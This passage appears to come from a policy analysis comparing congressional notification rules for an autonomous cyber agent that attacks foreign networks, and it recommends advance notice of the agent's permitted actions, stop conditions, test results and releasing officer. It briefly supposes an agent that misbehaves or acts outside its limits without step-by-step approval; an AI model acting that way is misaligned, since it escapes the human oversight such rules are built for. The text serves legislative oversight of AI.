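| Rule | When Congress would hear | Whether it covers this attack |
|---|---|---|
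| Coons-Reed notice (proposed) | At least 30 days before the agent's first unmonitored use | Only if officials did not exempt the agent as non-lethal |
| Section 395 | Within 48 hours after the attack | Yes, if the two countries are not openly at war and the risk is at least medium |
| Section 396 | Within 48 hours after the attack | Yes, if a military department had approved the agent as a weapon |
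| Senate committee's rule for AI contractors (proposed) | Within ten days after a contractor learns of an acute risk | Only if the agent misbehaved and a large contractor was involved |
| Kelly's incident repository (proposed) | At a classified briefing held at least twice a year | Only if something went wrong, and perhaps only as part of a trend |

Only the Coons-Reed notice would come early enough to change what the agent did, but it would probably not apply. Shortening the 48-hour deadline would not help much, because even a notice sent at 2:10 would be too late. Congress would do better to require advance notice for any agent that may damage foreign networks without approval at each step, whether or not officials consider it lethal. The notice could state which actions the agent may take, what makes it stop, how it performed in tests and which officer can release it. The committees could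 then use the 48-hour notice to check whether the agent had stayed within those limits and, if it had not, call that officer to explain.
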